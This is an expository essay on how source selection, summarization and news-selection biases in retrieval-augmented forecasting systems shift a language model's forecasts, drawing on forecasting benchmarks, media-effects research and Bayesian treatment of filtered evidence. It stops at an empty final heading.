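# How source selection and summarization in retrieval shape an AI system's beliefs

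## How a retrieval system turns documents into a judgement

A retrieval-augmented system searches for documents and gives them, or summaries of them, to a language model as it answers a question. Developers build such systems because a language model learns from text gathered up to a certain date and has no information about later events. The system searches a corpus, which is the whole collection of documents it can return. Only a small part of the corpus reaches the model's context, the text the model has before it when it answers. Software chooses which documents to keep and which of their details to pass on, and those choices can bias the answer even when every sentence passed on is true.

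Forecasting is a convenient place to study this, since the answer is a number and events later settle how good it was.

### One question from search to forecast

In November 2023, a prediction market took bets on whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by the end of the month. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the question to a system they had built at the University of California, Berkeley. The system used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that are now long out of date, but later forecasting systems use much the same sequence of steps.

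GPT-4 receives the question and its background and writes six short search queries, some on the question itself and some on sub-questions (for an election, campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls). The system sends each query, along with the question itself, to two news services and takes the top ten English-language articles from each. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then scores every article for relevance to the question, and the system discards the low scorers. Finally, GPT-3.5 condenses each remaining article to 100 words or fewer, with instructions to keep any detail that would help with the question.

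In the reasoning step, the model receives the fifteen most relevant summaries. It restates the question, lists reasons for No and for Yes, rates the strength of each, and combines them into a first probability. It then checks that number for over- or underconfidence and gives a final one. The system collects six forecasts this way, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a copy of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on reasoning that led to more accurate forecasts than the human crowd's.

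Finally, the system averages the six forecasts, halving the weight of the one furthest from the median and sharing the removed weight equally among the other five. If the forecasts were 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 60%, a plain average would be 20%, while this one would be 16%.

Halawi and colleagues print in full one of the further-trained model's forecasts for the McCarthy question. The forecast listed his stated indecision and the absence of anything firmer than speculation in the articles as reasons against resignation. The reasons it listed in favour were his hints that he might want to "get the hell out", his loss of the speakership and pressure from opponents. It included no base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen before considering any news about the present case, and only noted that the rate for such resignations was "not well-established". The final probability of resignation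 was 20%. The system had retrieved articles dated 30 November, the day of the deadline, stating that no announcement had come. The crowd's forecast had dropped to 1% by then, and the question resolved No.

Halawi and colleagues attribute the 20% to hedging, which they suspect is a by-product of safety training. The articles may also have contributed, because the case for Yes drew largely on coverage of McCarthy's hints and troubles, and the context included no figure for how often members of Congress leave mid-term. Separating these explanations requires more than a single forecast. It requires comparing the model's answers with and without the articles.

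### What "belief" means

That comparison also gives "belief" a workable meaning. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a model's stated belief as its response to a question. They write p(y | x, ∅) for the probability of answer y to question x with an empty context, and p(y | x, c) for the probability when the context contains text c. A belief shift is the change from the first to the second. They add that a stated belief need not match anything inside the model, and the definition used here doesn't require it to. An induced belief is the answer or probability a model gives after reading a set of documents, compared with what it gives without them. Researchers measure it by ablation, running the same model on the same question with one input added or removed.

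Reading can produce such shifts even when nobody is trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues asked six models to support or oppose statements on subjects such as gun control, before and after the models read political writings of up to 80,000 words. Stated beliefs shifted by 6.7% in the least affected model, GPT-OSS-120B, and by 27.2% in the most affected, Grok 4. When the models searched the web and gathered their own material, the shifts were smaller, from 1.7% to 10.8%. Unlike opinions on gun control, forecasts can be checked against a later outcome to see whether the first or second answer was better.

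A forecasting system's estimate combines what the model learned in training with what it has just read. Halawi and colleagues took care to separate the two. The training data of their main GPT-4 version ended in April 2023. When they asked it about 20 major events from June to September of that year, it either responded that it didn't know or made something up. It correctly answered every question about 20 events from before the cut-off. The system's information about McCarthy's autumn therefore came from the question's background text and the articles. The rest came from training, including its general picture of how politicians weigh a resignation and, if the researchers are right, its tendency to avoid probabilities as low as 1%.

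### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy in this field is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. On the McCarthy question, the model's forecast of 20% scored 0.20² = 0.04 and the crowd's forecast of 1% scored 0.01² = 0.0001. If he had resigned, the model would have scored 0.80² = 0.64 and the crowd 0.99² = 0.98. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

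The score rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster reports f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero only when f equals p. If an event has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16 and reporting 0% gives 0.20.

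### What retrieval adds

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. For each question, they simulated forecasts on up to five dates and restricted the search to articles published by each date. They also tested versions of the system with parts removed.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
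|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no news | 0.206 | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 with retrieved news | 0.186 | 70.6% |
| Full system, with further-trained model | 0.179 | 71.5% |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 77.0% |

Retrieval cut the score by 0.020, with standard errors of about 0.002. The researchers warn that those errors are probably somewhat too small, because forecasts on the same question at different dates are not independent. The cut closed about a third of the gap between the bare model and the crowd, and further training brought the total to nearly half. The benefit of extra coverage is less clear, because when the system found at least five relevant articles, its score improved to 0.175 but the crowd's also improved, to 0.142, so the gap did not narrow.

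Other studies from 2024 found no benefit from search. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) offer two explanations, both based on experiments with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. One is that the searches were poor. With three fixed queries and the weaker of two commercial search services, their forecaster scored 0.122, barely better than its 0.123 without search. When it could choose each query based on earlier results and used the better service, its score improved to 0.114.

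The other explanation is that many tests give the model the current price on a prediction market, which already reflects much of the news. On questions drawn from such markets, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when Alur and colleagues withheld the price, and from 0.103 to 0.075 when they supplied it. The price alone scored 0.096. Most questions people ask an AI system have no market price, so the result without the price is probably more relevant to ordinary use.

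When a system is tested on past events, its searches can return articles written or updated after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such later information. They also tested the system on markets that were still open, where no leak is possible, and its accuracy was close to the market's in that modest sample.

### Retrieval-based forecasters in 2025 and 2026

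The Bridgewater system runs several agents that search independently. A supervising model identifies where they disagree and searches again to settle those points, and a statistical correction then moves hedged probabilities closer to 0 or 1. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, the system scored 0.1076, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.1110, but the difference is too small to show that either was better. On a harder set of questions drawn from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

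The same result appeared later on the public leaderboard. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still reported superforecasters ahead of the best model, with scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which ranked first, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines the forecasts of several models. This closely resembles the 2024 pipeline, apart from the attention to recency.

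The significance of parity on this benchmark is disputed. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that improving machines are being compared with a human baseline frozen in 2024. Good Judgment has a plain commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the point about the baseline and planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Of 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they had been given, and none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it.

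A tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, addresses the complaint about old baselines because ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. The organizers score a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a deficit far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose chat models lag the specialized forecasters by only about six months.

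News summaries remain central to many of these systems. Metaculus gives its own bots a prompt containing the question, the rules for resolving it, and then many paragraphs of summarized news, presented as coming from a research assistant. It also asks the bots for the outcome "if nothing changed" and recommends giving extra weight to the status quo. So even a bot built on a much stronger model than GPT-4 starts from news that an earlier step selected and summarized.

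### Better on average, tilted on a subject

A system can have a good average score and still be consistently biased on particular subjects. The Brier score helps hide this bias because it squares each error, which discards the error's direction. Suppose that retrieved news pushes every forecast about one war five percentage points too high, on top of errors that otherwise cancel out. The expected score on those questions worsens by 0.05², or 0.0025, which is an eighth of the 0.020 that retrieval gained in the Berkeley test. If a tenth of the questions are about the war, the overall score worsens by 0.00025, which nobody would notice on a leaderboard. But someone who consults the system only about that war would get the full five-point bias in every forecast.

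*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that English-language news pushed models' forecasts towards Russian capture of Ukrainian territory. The bias made up only 2–9% of total error, and forecasts on diplomatic questions did not suffer.

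## What studies of news audiences found about selection and framing

Since the 1950s, communication researchers have studied how accurate news can leave its audience with a skewed picture of events. A retrieval system retrieves many of the same articles, so this research suggests where a bias like the one in the Ukraine forecasts may come from.

### How events become news

David Manning White's *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950) examined a week of decisions by one editor who chose agency stories for an American newspaper. The editor used about a tenth of the copy he received and noted why he had rejected the rest. Often he had run out of space, but some notes recorded a dislike of the subject or a suspicion of propaganda. Researchers call this sorting "gatekeeping", and they call the qualities that help a story get selected "news values".

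The best-known list of news values, from Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), has twelve entries. They derived it by comparing the world to a mass of radio stations and asking which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. They predicted that events are more likely to be reported if they are big, clear or unexpected, matter to the audience, or fit what it already expects. A subject already in the news tends to stay there, and an editor may accept a less newsworthy story if it balances the day's mix. They also expected the news, at least in Western countries, to favor powerful nations, prominent people, negative events, and events for which an individual can be credited or blamed.

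The remaining factor is timing. A murder begins and ends between one morning's paper and the next, so a daily paper can tell the whole story. Economic development takes decades, and no single day's progress makes a headline. Newspapers don't cover a dam's construction until the inauguration. Timing also helps explain the preference for bad news, since a house that took months to build can burn down in an hour. Galtung and Ruge add that people agree more readily about what is bad than about what is good, that bad news fits the mood of an anxious public, and that people used to gradual progress find setbacks more surprising.

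They also proposed that everyone who handles a story, from the reporter to the reader, selects by similar criteria and then emphasises whatever made the story newsworthy. If so, the effects multiply. Suppose each of three editors in a chain passes on 60% of dramatic stories and 30% of undramatic ones. Starting from equal numbers, the reader receives eight dramatic stories for every undramatic one (0.6³ / 0.3³ = 8), although each editor favoured drama by only two to one. A retrieval system adds a search, a relevance score and a summary to the chain, and developers have to test whether those steps favour the same kinds of story.

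Galtung and Ruge checked parts of their theory against 1,262 pieces about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus in four Norwegian newspapers. As they had predicted, coverage of a distant nation focused heavily on its leaders. Top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of news items about the Congo crisis, and top Belgian leaders in 15%. But a newspaper archive contains only the events that were reported, and *International News* (1974), a critique in the same journal, argues that attempts to test the theory neglected data from outside the media. It also argues that the theory may be impossible to disprove. The theory is flexible because an event that lacks one quality can make up for it with another, and there are 924 ways to have exactly six of the twelve qualities.

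Later lists keep most of the same entries. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) applied their earlier revised list to 711 leading stories in ten British newspapers from November 2014. They classed 442 stories (62%) as bad news, 345 (49%) as surprising and 137 (19%) as good news, with some stories counted under several headings. They then added new entries, including conflict, exclusivity and "shareability", which is how likely people are to share a story on social media.

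Audiences reinforce the preference for bad news. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analyses experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on its visitors. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports a similar preference in the links people post.

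### Deaths in the news and deaths in the population

Death records let researchers compare news coverage with a count made outside the media. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes that accounted for about three-quarters of US deaths in 2023. The researchers counted how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

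The terrorism ratio is so large because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year. That is 0.0007% of roughly 2.3 million deaths, so a ratio of 18,000 means that terrorism took up about an eighth of the newspaper's coverage of these causes.

News organizations have an understandable reason not to match their coverage to the death statistics, and Our World in Data doesn't argue that they should. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the headline would never change. But anyone who estimated risks by counting articles would be badly wrong, even if every article were accurate, because outlets choose stories for their content rather than to reflect how common the events are. Adding outlets with different politics would barely have helped, because the three organizations divided their coverage among causes of death in much the same way.

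People also miss slow improvements. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that there was more crime than a year earlier, while crime rates fell a great deal over the period. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. This doesn't show that the news caused the worry, because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have reason both to worry and to follow crime news.

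### What people come to think important

The same difficulty affected the first study of agenda-setting, the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people think are important. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they saw as the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts serving the town gave each issue. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reports a correlation of 0.967 (1 would be a perfect match) between the emphasis on each issue in major news items and the voters' emphasis on it.

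Voters may have taken their priorities from the news, but editors also cater to what readers already care about, and everyone in Chapel Hill was living through the Vietnam War and unrest at home. The correlation also covered only five broad issues and pooled the answers of all 100 voters, so it couldn't show that any individual's priorities had followed the news that person saw.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested causation by editing the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what they presented as recordings of the previous evening's newscast, on four consecutive days. They had spliced in real stories from earlier broadcasts about a chosen problem, such as weaknesses in American defence, and removed stories that didn't suit the experiment. Participants rated the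 importance of several national problems before the first newscast and again a day after the last.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes of defence stories, and defence rose from sixth to second in their ranking of eight problems. Its rank stayed stable among 15 people who saw no such stories. In the second experiment, with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw stories about pollution. Stories about inflation had no effect, perhaps because participants had already given inflation an average of 18.5 points out of 20. The groups were very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but random assignment makes it much safer to infer causation here than in the Chapel Hill study.

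The researchers also examined why the stories influenced some viewers more than others. How much viewers remembered of the stories made no detectable difference. But the more objections a viewer raised to the stories, the less important the problem became in that viewer's ratings, relative to other viewers' ratings (a correlation of −0.40). People who knew more about politics raised more objections.

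The first large randomized experiment on agenda-setting with working newsrooms came 35 years later, in King, Schneer and White's *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). The researchers spent nearly five years negotiating with 48 mostly small American outlets. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a policy area such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run.

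On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they produced an average of 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7% of a normal day's volume and 10.4% of a normal week's. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. About three extra articles, mostly from small publications, had changed what people across the country were discussing. The experiment measured what people posted, which isn't quite the same as what they thought important. The researchers also chose quiet weeks, so the effect might be different in a busier one.

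### From "important" to "the standard of judgement"

Another effect of coverage is priming. When the news dwells on a problem, people give it more weight in judging whoever is responsible for it. Suppose a viewer rates a president 2 out of 10 on defence and 8 on the economy. If both count equally, the overall rating is 5. After a week of defence stories, the viewer might give defence 80% of the weight. The overall rating would then fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, even though the viewer's ratings on defence and the economy stayed the same.

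Iyengar and colleagues tested for this by asking participants to rate President Carter's performance on each problem and overall. In the second experiment, the correlation between the defence rating and the overall rating, after adjustment for party loyalty, was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. Pollution and inflation showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker for judgements of Carter's competence and absent for judgements of his integrity, which have less to do with how he handled these problems. With about 15 people in each group, the exact correlations are not very reliable. The results of the first experiment were also more mixed, with defence coverage weakening the link between Carter's defence record and his perceived competence.

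Priming could be important for a retrieval system because a question about the future usually has many relevant considerations. For example, if a model is asked whether two governments will sign a treaty by June, articles about angry speeches could lead it to give a lot of weight to the mood of the talks and almost none to how long such negotiations usually take. Its forecast would then be skewed even though it held no false beliefs about either.

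### Framing by wording and framing by choice of facts

Researchers use "framing" for two effects that call for different checks. One comes from changing the wording without changing the facts. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the standard demonstration. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

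| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. All four options also have an expected 200 survivors. The wording alone changed 50% of the answers.

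Readers may not have taken the two wordings as equivalent. David Mandel's *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) reports that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the framing effect disappeared when the text specified exact numbers. If so, people were responding sensibly to what they thought the sentence implied. Whether or not this explanation is right, a summarizer that turns "400 died" into "200 survived" could still change a reader's judgement.

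The other kind of framing works through the choice of facts. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading. Entman lists four functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors, and offered American support for their opponents as the remedy. Entman stresses that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

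This kind of framing overlaps with agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how their field expanded from studying the prominence of issues to studying which attributes of an issue or candidate are prominent. For example, an article on a ceasefire might lead with the three violations since Monday or with the fact that schools have been open for a week. Both facts can be true, but they support different forecasts.

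A checker can use the text alone to test whether wording affects the answer, for example by rewriting "a 10% chance of failure" as "a 90% chance of success" and seeing whether the answer changes. To find facts that the article omits, such as the schools that were open, the checker needs another source.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people see both sides of an issue. They gave participants different mixtures of arguments about limiting urban growth or about letting an extremist group hold a rally. Earlier participants had rated each argument as strong or weak. Seeing competing arguments reduced framing effects but did not eliminate them. Opinions depended more on the strength of the arguments than on how often people saw them. Strong arguments from opposing sides tended to offset each other, and a weak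 argument set against a strong one could backfire.

These results support showing a model both sides of a question, but also suggest that adding one token article for the other side may not help much. Opposing articles can also leave out the same fact. For example, a hopeful and a gloomy report on the same peace talks may both fail to mention how often such talks succeed.

### How far a language model resembles a news audience

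A model answering a question about recent events depends on what others select for it, much as a television viewer does. The model in the Berkeley forecasting system had at most about 1,500 words of summarized news on each question, and little else with which to dispute a one-sided account. In New Haven, the viewers who knew least about politics were the least able to argue against the coverage and the most easily swayed by it. By analogy, a model should depend most on its articles when the subject is new. Tests on models have to confirm this prediction, which is based on human behaviour.

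Agenda-setting in its original sense matters less for a single query, because the user has already chosen the subject. But the coverage can still determine which considerations are available to the model. The McCarthy forecast may be an example, since it focused on his hints and troubles and included no base rate.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. People choose a newspaper they like, skip the dull pages and argue about the rest with friends, while a model receives whatever the search software returns. People also forget, and in the newsroom experiment the effect on public discussion had faded to about zero by the sixth day. An article in a model's context stays there in full until the software removes it. After that, it has no effect unless the system has stored something from it.

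A model can also read hundreds of articles on one question, which almost no human reader would do. This helps when the first few articles missed something that others report, but much less when the whole press has neglected a subject, as the figures on heart disease show.

News may also change different kinds of beliefs in humans than in models. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) showed readers of the German news site Focus Online either a true story or a false version of it, and explained the deception afterwards. Among those who read a single true story reporting that crime had fallen, 68.5% correctly answered that it had, compared with 35.2% of those who read the false version. The two groups barely differed in how safe they felt or in their views on policy. Results on unemployment, renewable energy and the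 gender pay gap were similar. When the same crime stories appeared as paid content from an unknown website, the gap in factual answers was still 23.7 percentage points, compared with 33.3 for the site's own news.

The study tested whether stories were true, so it doesn't directly address selection or framing. It suggests that people can absorb a reported fact quickly while keeping their opinions. Language models' opinions may be less stable, since Geng and colleagues found that political reading shifted models' stated opinions as well. But the models were given far more text than the German readers, who saw one short item, so the two results can't be fairly compared.

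Researchers can run a model again without the articles, and this is its most useful difference from a news audience. King and his co-authors needed 35 pairs of weeks because nobody can show a country the same week both with and without a set of articles. With a model, researchers can repeat each version enough times to average out chance variation, and an article shown in one run doesn't affect the next.

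Even so, a model with an empty context has probably already seen a great deal of journalism in its training text, and it may have learned from that text to expect the dramatic outcomes that newspapers favour. Removing the articles therefore shows what they added to the answer, but not how much of the rest came from older news.

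## How far a selected set of reports should move a belief

To judge whether retrieved articles have moved a model's forecast too far, a checker needs to know how far they should have moved it. Bayes' rule provides that standard. In its odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

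With news, it is easy to misidentify the evidence. A newspaper reader doesn't observe a protest, but observes that an editor chose to print a story about one. Such a story is selected evidence, meaning evidence that reached the reader because of what it says. The right likelihood is therefore the probability of seeing these reports, and no others, given both the state of the world and the rule for choosing what to report. If R is everything the reader sees, including the gaps, and s is the selection rule, the likelihood ratio is

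P(R | event, s) / P(R | no event, s).

### Four warnings in ten days

Suppose a coup has a prior probability of 5%. On each of ten days, a warning sign appears with probability 0.6 if the coup is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, independently of the other days. A newspaper reports every warning sign and prints nothing about quiet days. A reader finds four reports.

Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A reader who counts only the reports multiplies the prior odds by 3⁴ = 81. The odds become 81 to 19, a probability of 81%.

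But the reader also knows that six days passed without a report. A quiet day has a probability of 0.4 if the coup is coming and 0.8 if it isn't, so each one halves the odds, and six divide them by 64. The full likelihood ratio is 81 / 64, or about 1.27, which raises the probability only from 5% to 6.2%.

The second answer is less surprising when the four warnings are compared with the number expected. Over ten days, there would be six warnings on average if the coup were coming and two if it weren't. Four is halfway between, so it is very weak evidence either way.

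The two kinds of evidence nearly cancel, as logarithms show. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) notes that each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, whatever the prior. If one unit is a doubling of the odds, the four reports add 1.58 units each, or 6.34 in total, and the six quiet days subtract one unit each, or 6 in total.

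### The same reports under other rules

The 6% answer depends on the newspaper reporting every warning. Other rules could have produced the same four reports.

| Selection rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper reports every warning | 1.27 | 6% |
| An editor has room for four warnings and picks them at random from all ten days | 7.8 | 29% |
| The newspaper reports each warning with probability 0.5 | 17.9 | 49% |
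| A reporter works on only four days, fixed in advance, and reports whatever happens | 81 | 81% |

Under the last rule, the other six days would have produced no reports whether or not a coup was coming. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reader who counts only the reports is right. Silence matters more when a report was more likely to appear. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) describes the same principle in language learning, where learners infer more from the absence of a form they expected to hear.

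The editor can fill four slots whenever there were at least four warnings. The probability of that is 94.5% if the coup is coming and 12.1% if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 7.8. With thirty days to choose from, the editor could usually fill the slots whether or not the coup was coming, and the reader's probability of a coup would be only 5.7%. With a hundred days, the four reports would barely change that probability from what it was before the reader saw them.

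Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, opens with a long list of real crimes by cardiologists. Alexander then admits that he has no reason to think cardiologists are worse than anyone else. He credits Alyssa Vance with the term "Chinese robber fallacy", which means attacking a group for a problem that is just as common in other groups. He points out that if one in a thousand of more than a billion Chinese people were a robber, a hostile writer could give a million true examples without showing that robbery was unusually common.

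Readers need a denominator to interpret such examples. Alexander points out that many people have opinions about how common police brutality is in America without knowing roughly how many police officers there are. Someone who assumed there were 100,000 and then learned there were 500,000 would have to divide their estimated rate by five.

The general argument comes from *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker always announces every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%.

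Yudkowsky's essay applies the same reasoning to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 and shows that it is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, he opens door 2 half the time when the prize is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to have the prize. If he always opens door 2, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have it. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching to door 3 always loses.

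In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky considers someone who lists every point in favour of one conclusion. A listener's belief should rise with each point and then drop sharply when the speaker finishes, because the listener then knows there are no more. A reader can draw the same conclusion from the end of a list of search results only if the search ran out of relevant articles. The Berkeley system passed at most fifteen summaries to its model, so nobody could tell from a full list whether there were fifteen relevant articles or five hundred.

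Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. The four reports still count in full in the coup example. A reader who dismissed them as biased and counted only the six quiet days would put the probability at 0.08%, which is much too low.

### When publication is itself a signal

Sometimes the fact that a story appeared is informative before anyone reads it. In *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, Nimark (2013) builds an economic model on the newsroom saying that "dog bites man" isn't news but "man bites dog" is. He contrasts news with official statistics, which agencies normally publish on schedule whatever the figures are. His example of news is a Bloomberg Television segment on the stocks with the day's largest price movements.

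Let x′ be a rarer outcome than x″, and let S mean that a report appears. Dividing Bayes' rule for one outcome by Bayes' rule for the other gives

P(x′ | S) / P(x″ | S) = [P(S | x′) / P(S | x″)] × [P(x′) / P(x″)].

If unusual outcomes are more likely to be reported, the first factor on the right is greater than 1, so a report raises the odds that the outcome was unusual. By the same argument, the absence of a report lowers those odds.

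Suppose a stock moves by more than 5% on 2% of days, and the segment mentions it on 90% of those days and 1% of the others. A viewer who hears only the company's name should raise the probability of a large move from 2% to 65%. If the segment ends without mentioning the company, the probability should fall to 0.2%.

Nimark also shows that a vague report can leave a reader less certain than no report would. Suppose a quantity has a variance of 1 when no report appears and 4 when one does, because reports are more likely when the value is unusual. If the report's error has a variance of 2, reading it reduces the variance from 4 to 1 / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1.33, still more than 1. News reduces uncertainty on average, but a forecaster that becomes more confident with every article, however vague, is making a mistake.

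The evidence that this mechanism drives real economies is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. When Nimark fitted several models to American data, the best was one in which public information was available in every period and volatility changed for unrelated reasons. He accepts that this may cast doubt on the mechanism's practical importance.

Chahrour, Nimark and Pitschner later described editorial choices with a "news selection function", which maps the state of the world to what the media report. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is there any way to blame business cycles on the media?* (2021), they write that accurate news about unrepresentative parts of an economy can cause firms everywhere to hire too many or too few workers. In their model, as in the coup example, the error comes entirely from what the media leave out.

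### How people treat what they aren't shown

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn that tested whether people correct for selection when they know the exact rule. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if needed to make at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

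Correcting for the selection was fairly simple. If a participant had guessed "above", each missing number was 50, 70 or 90, with an expected value of 70. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one.

In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting two missing numbers as 70 each gives the correct estimate of 110. The control group's average estimate was 109.8. The group with missing numbers averaged 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 that results from ignoring those numbers.

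The same thing happened across all eight tasks, with 74 people in the selected group and 38 in the control group. Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a correct estimate, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Feedback on earlier tasks didn't help.

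Enke then investigated the cause. Most participants could average numbers above or below 100 when asked directly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, which removed the selection problem, but many people still averaged only what they saw. A one-line hint to pay attention to the missing numbers reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Many participants had apparently not thought about the missing numbers until the hint, but some couldn't correct for them even then.

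The experiment was deliberately simple. News readers rarely know the selection rule or how many stories are missing, so correcting for selection is probably harder for them.

Language models may make a similar error. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran small open models in a copy of the Berkeley pipeline on 500 questions, of which 15% resolved yes. The average forecast was 20% when the system retrieved no documents and 46% when it retrieved three to five. Events with more coverage may have been more likely to happen, but one model's average forecast on the same questions also rose from 33% without retrieval to 49% with it.

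This behavior could come from a model that counts reports and ignores the absence of reports, or from one that gives each report too much weight. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. In a test that added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of cases.

### When nobody knows the selection rule

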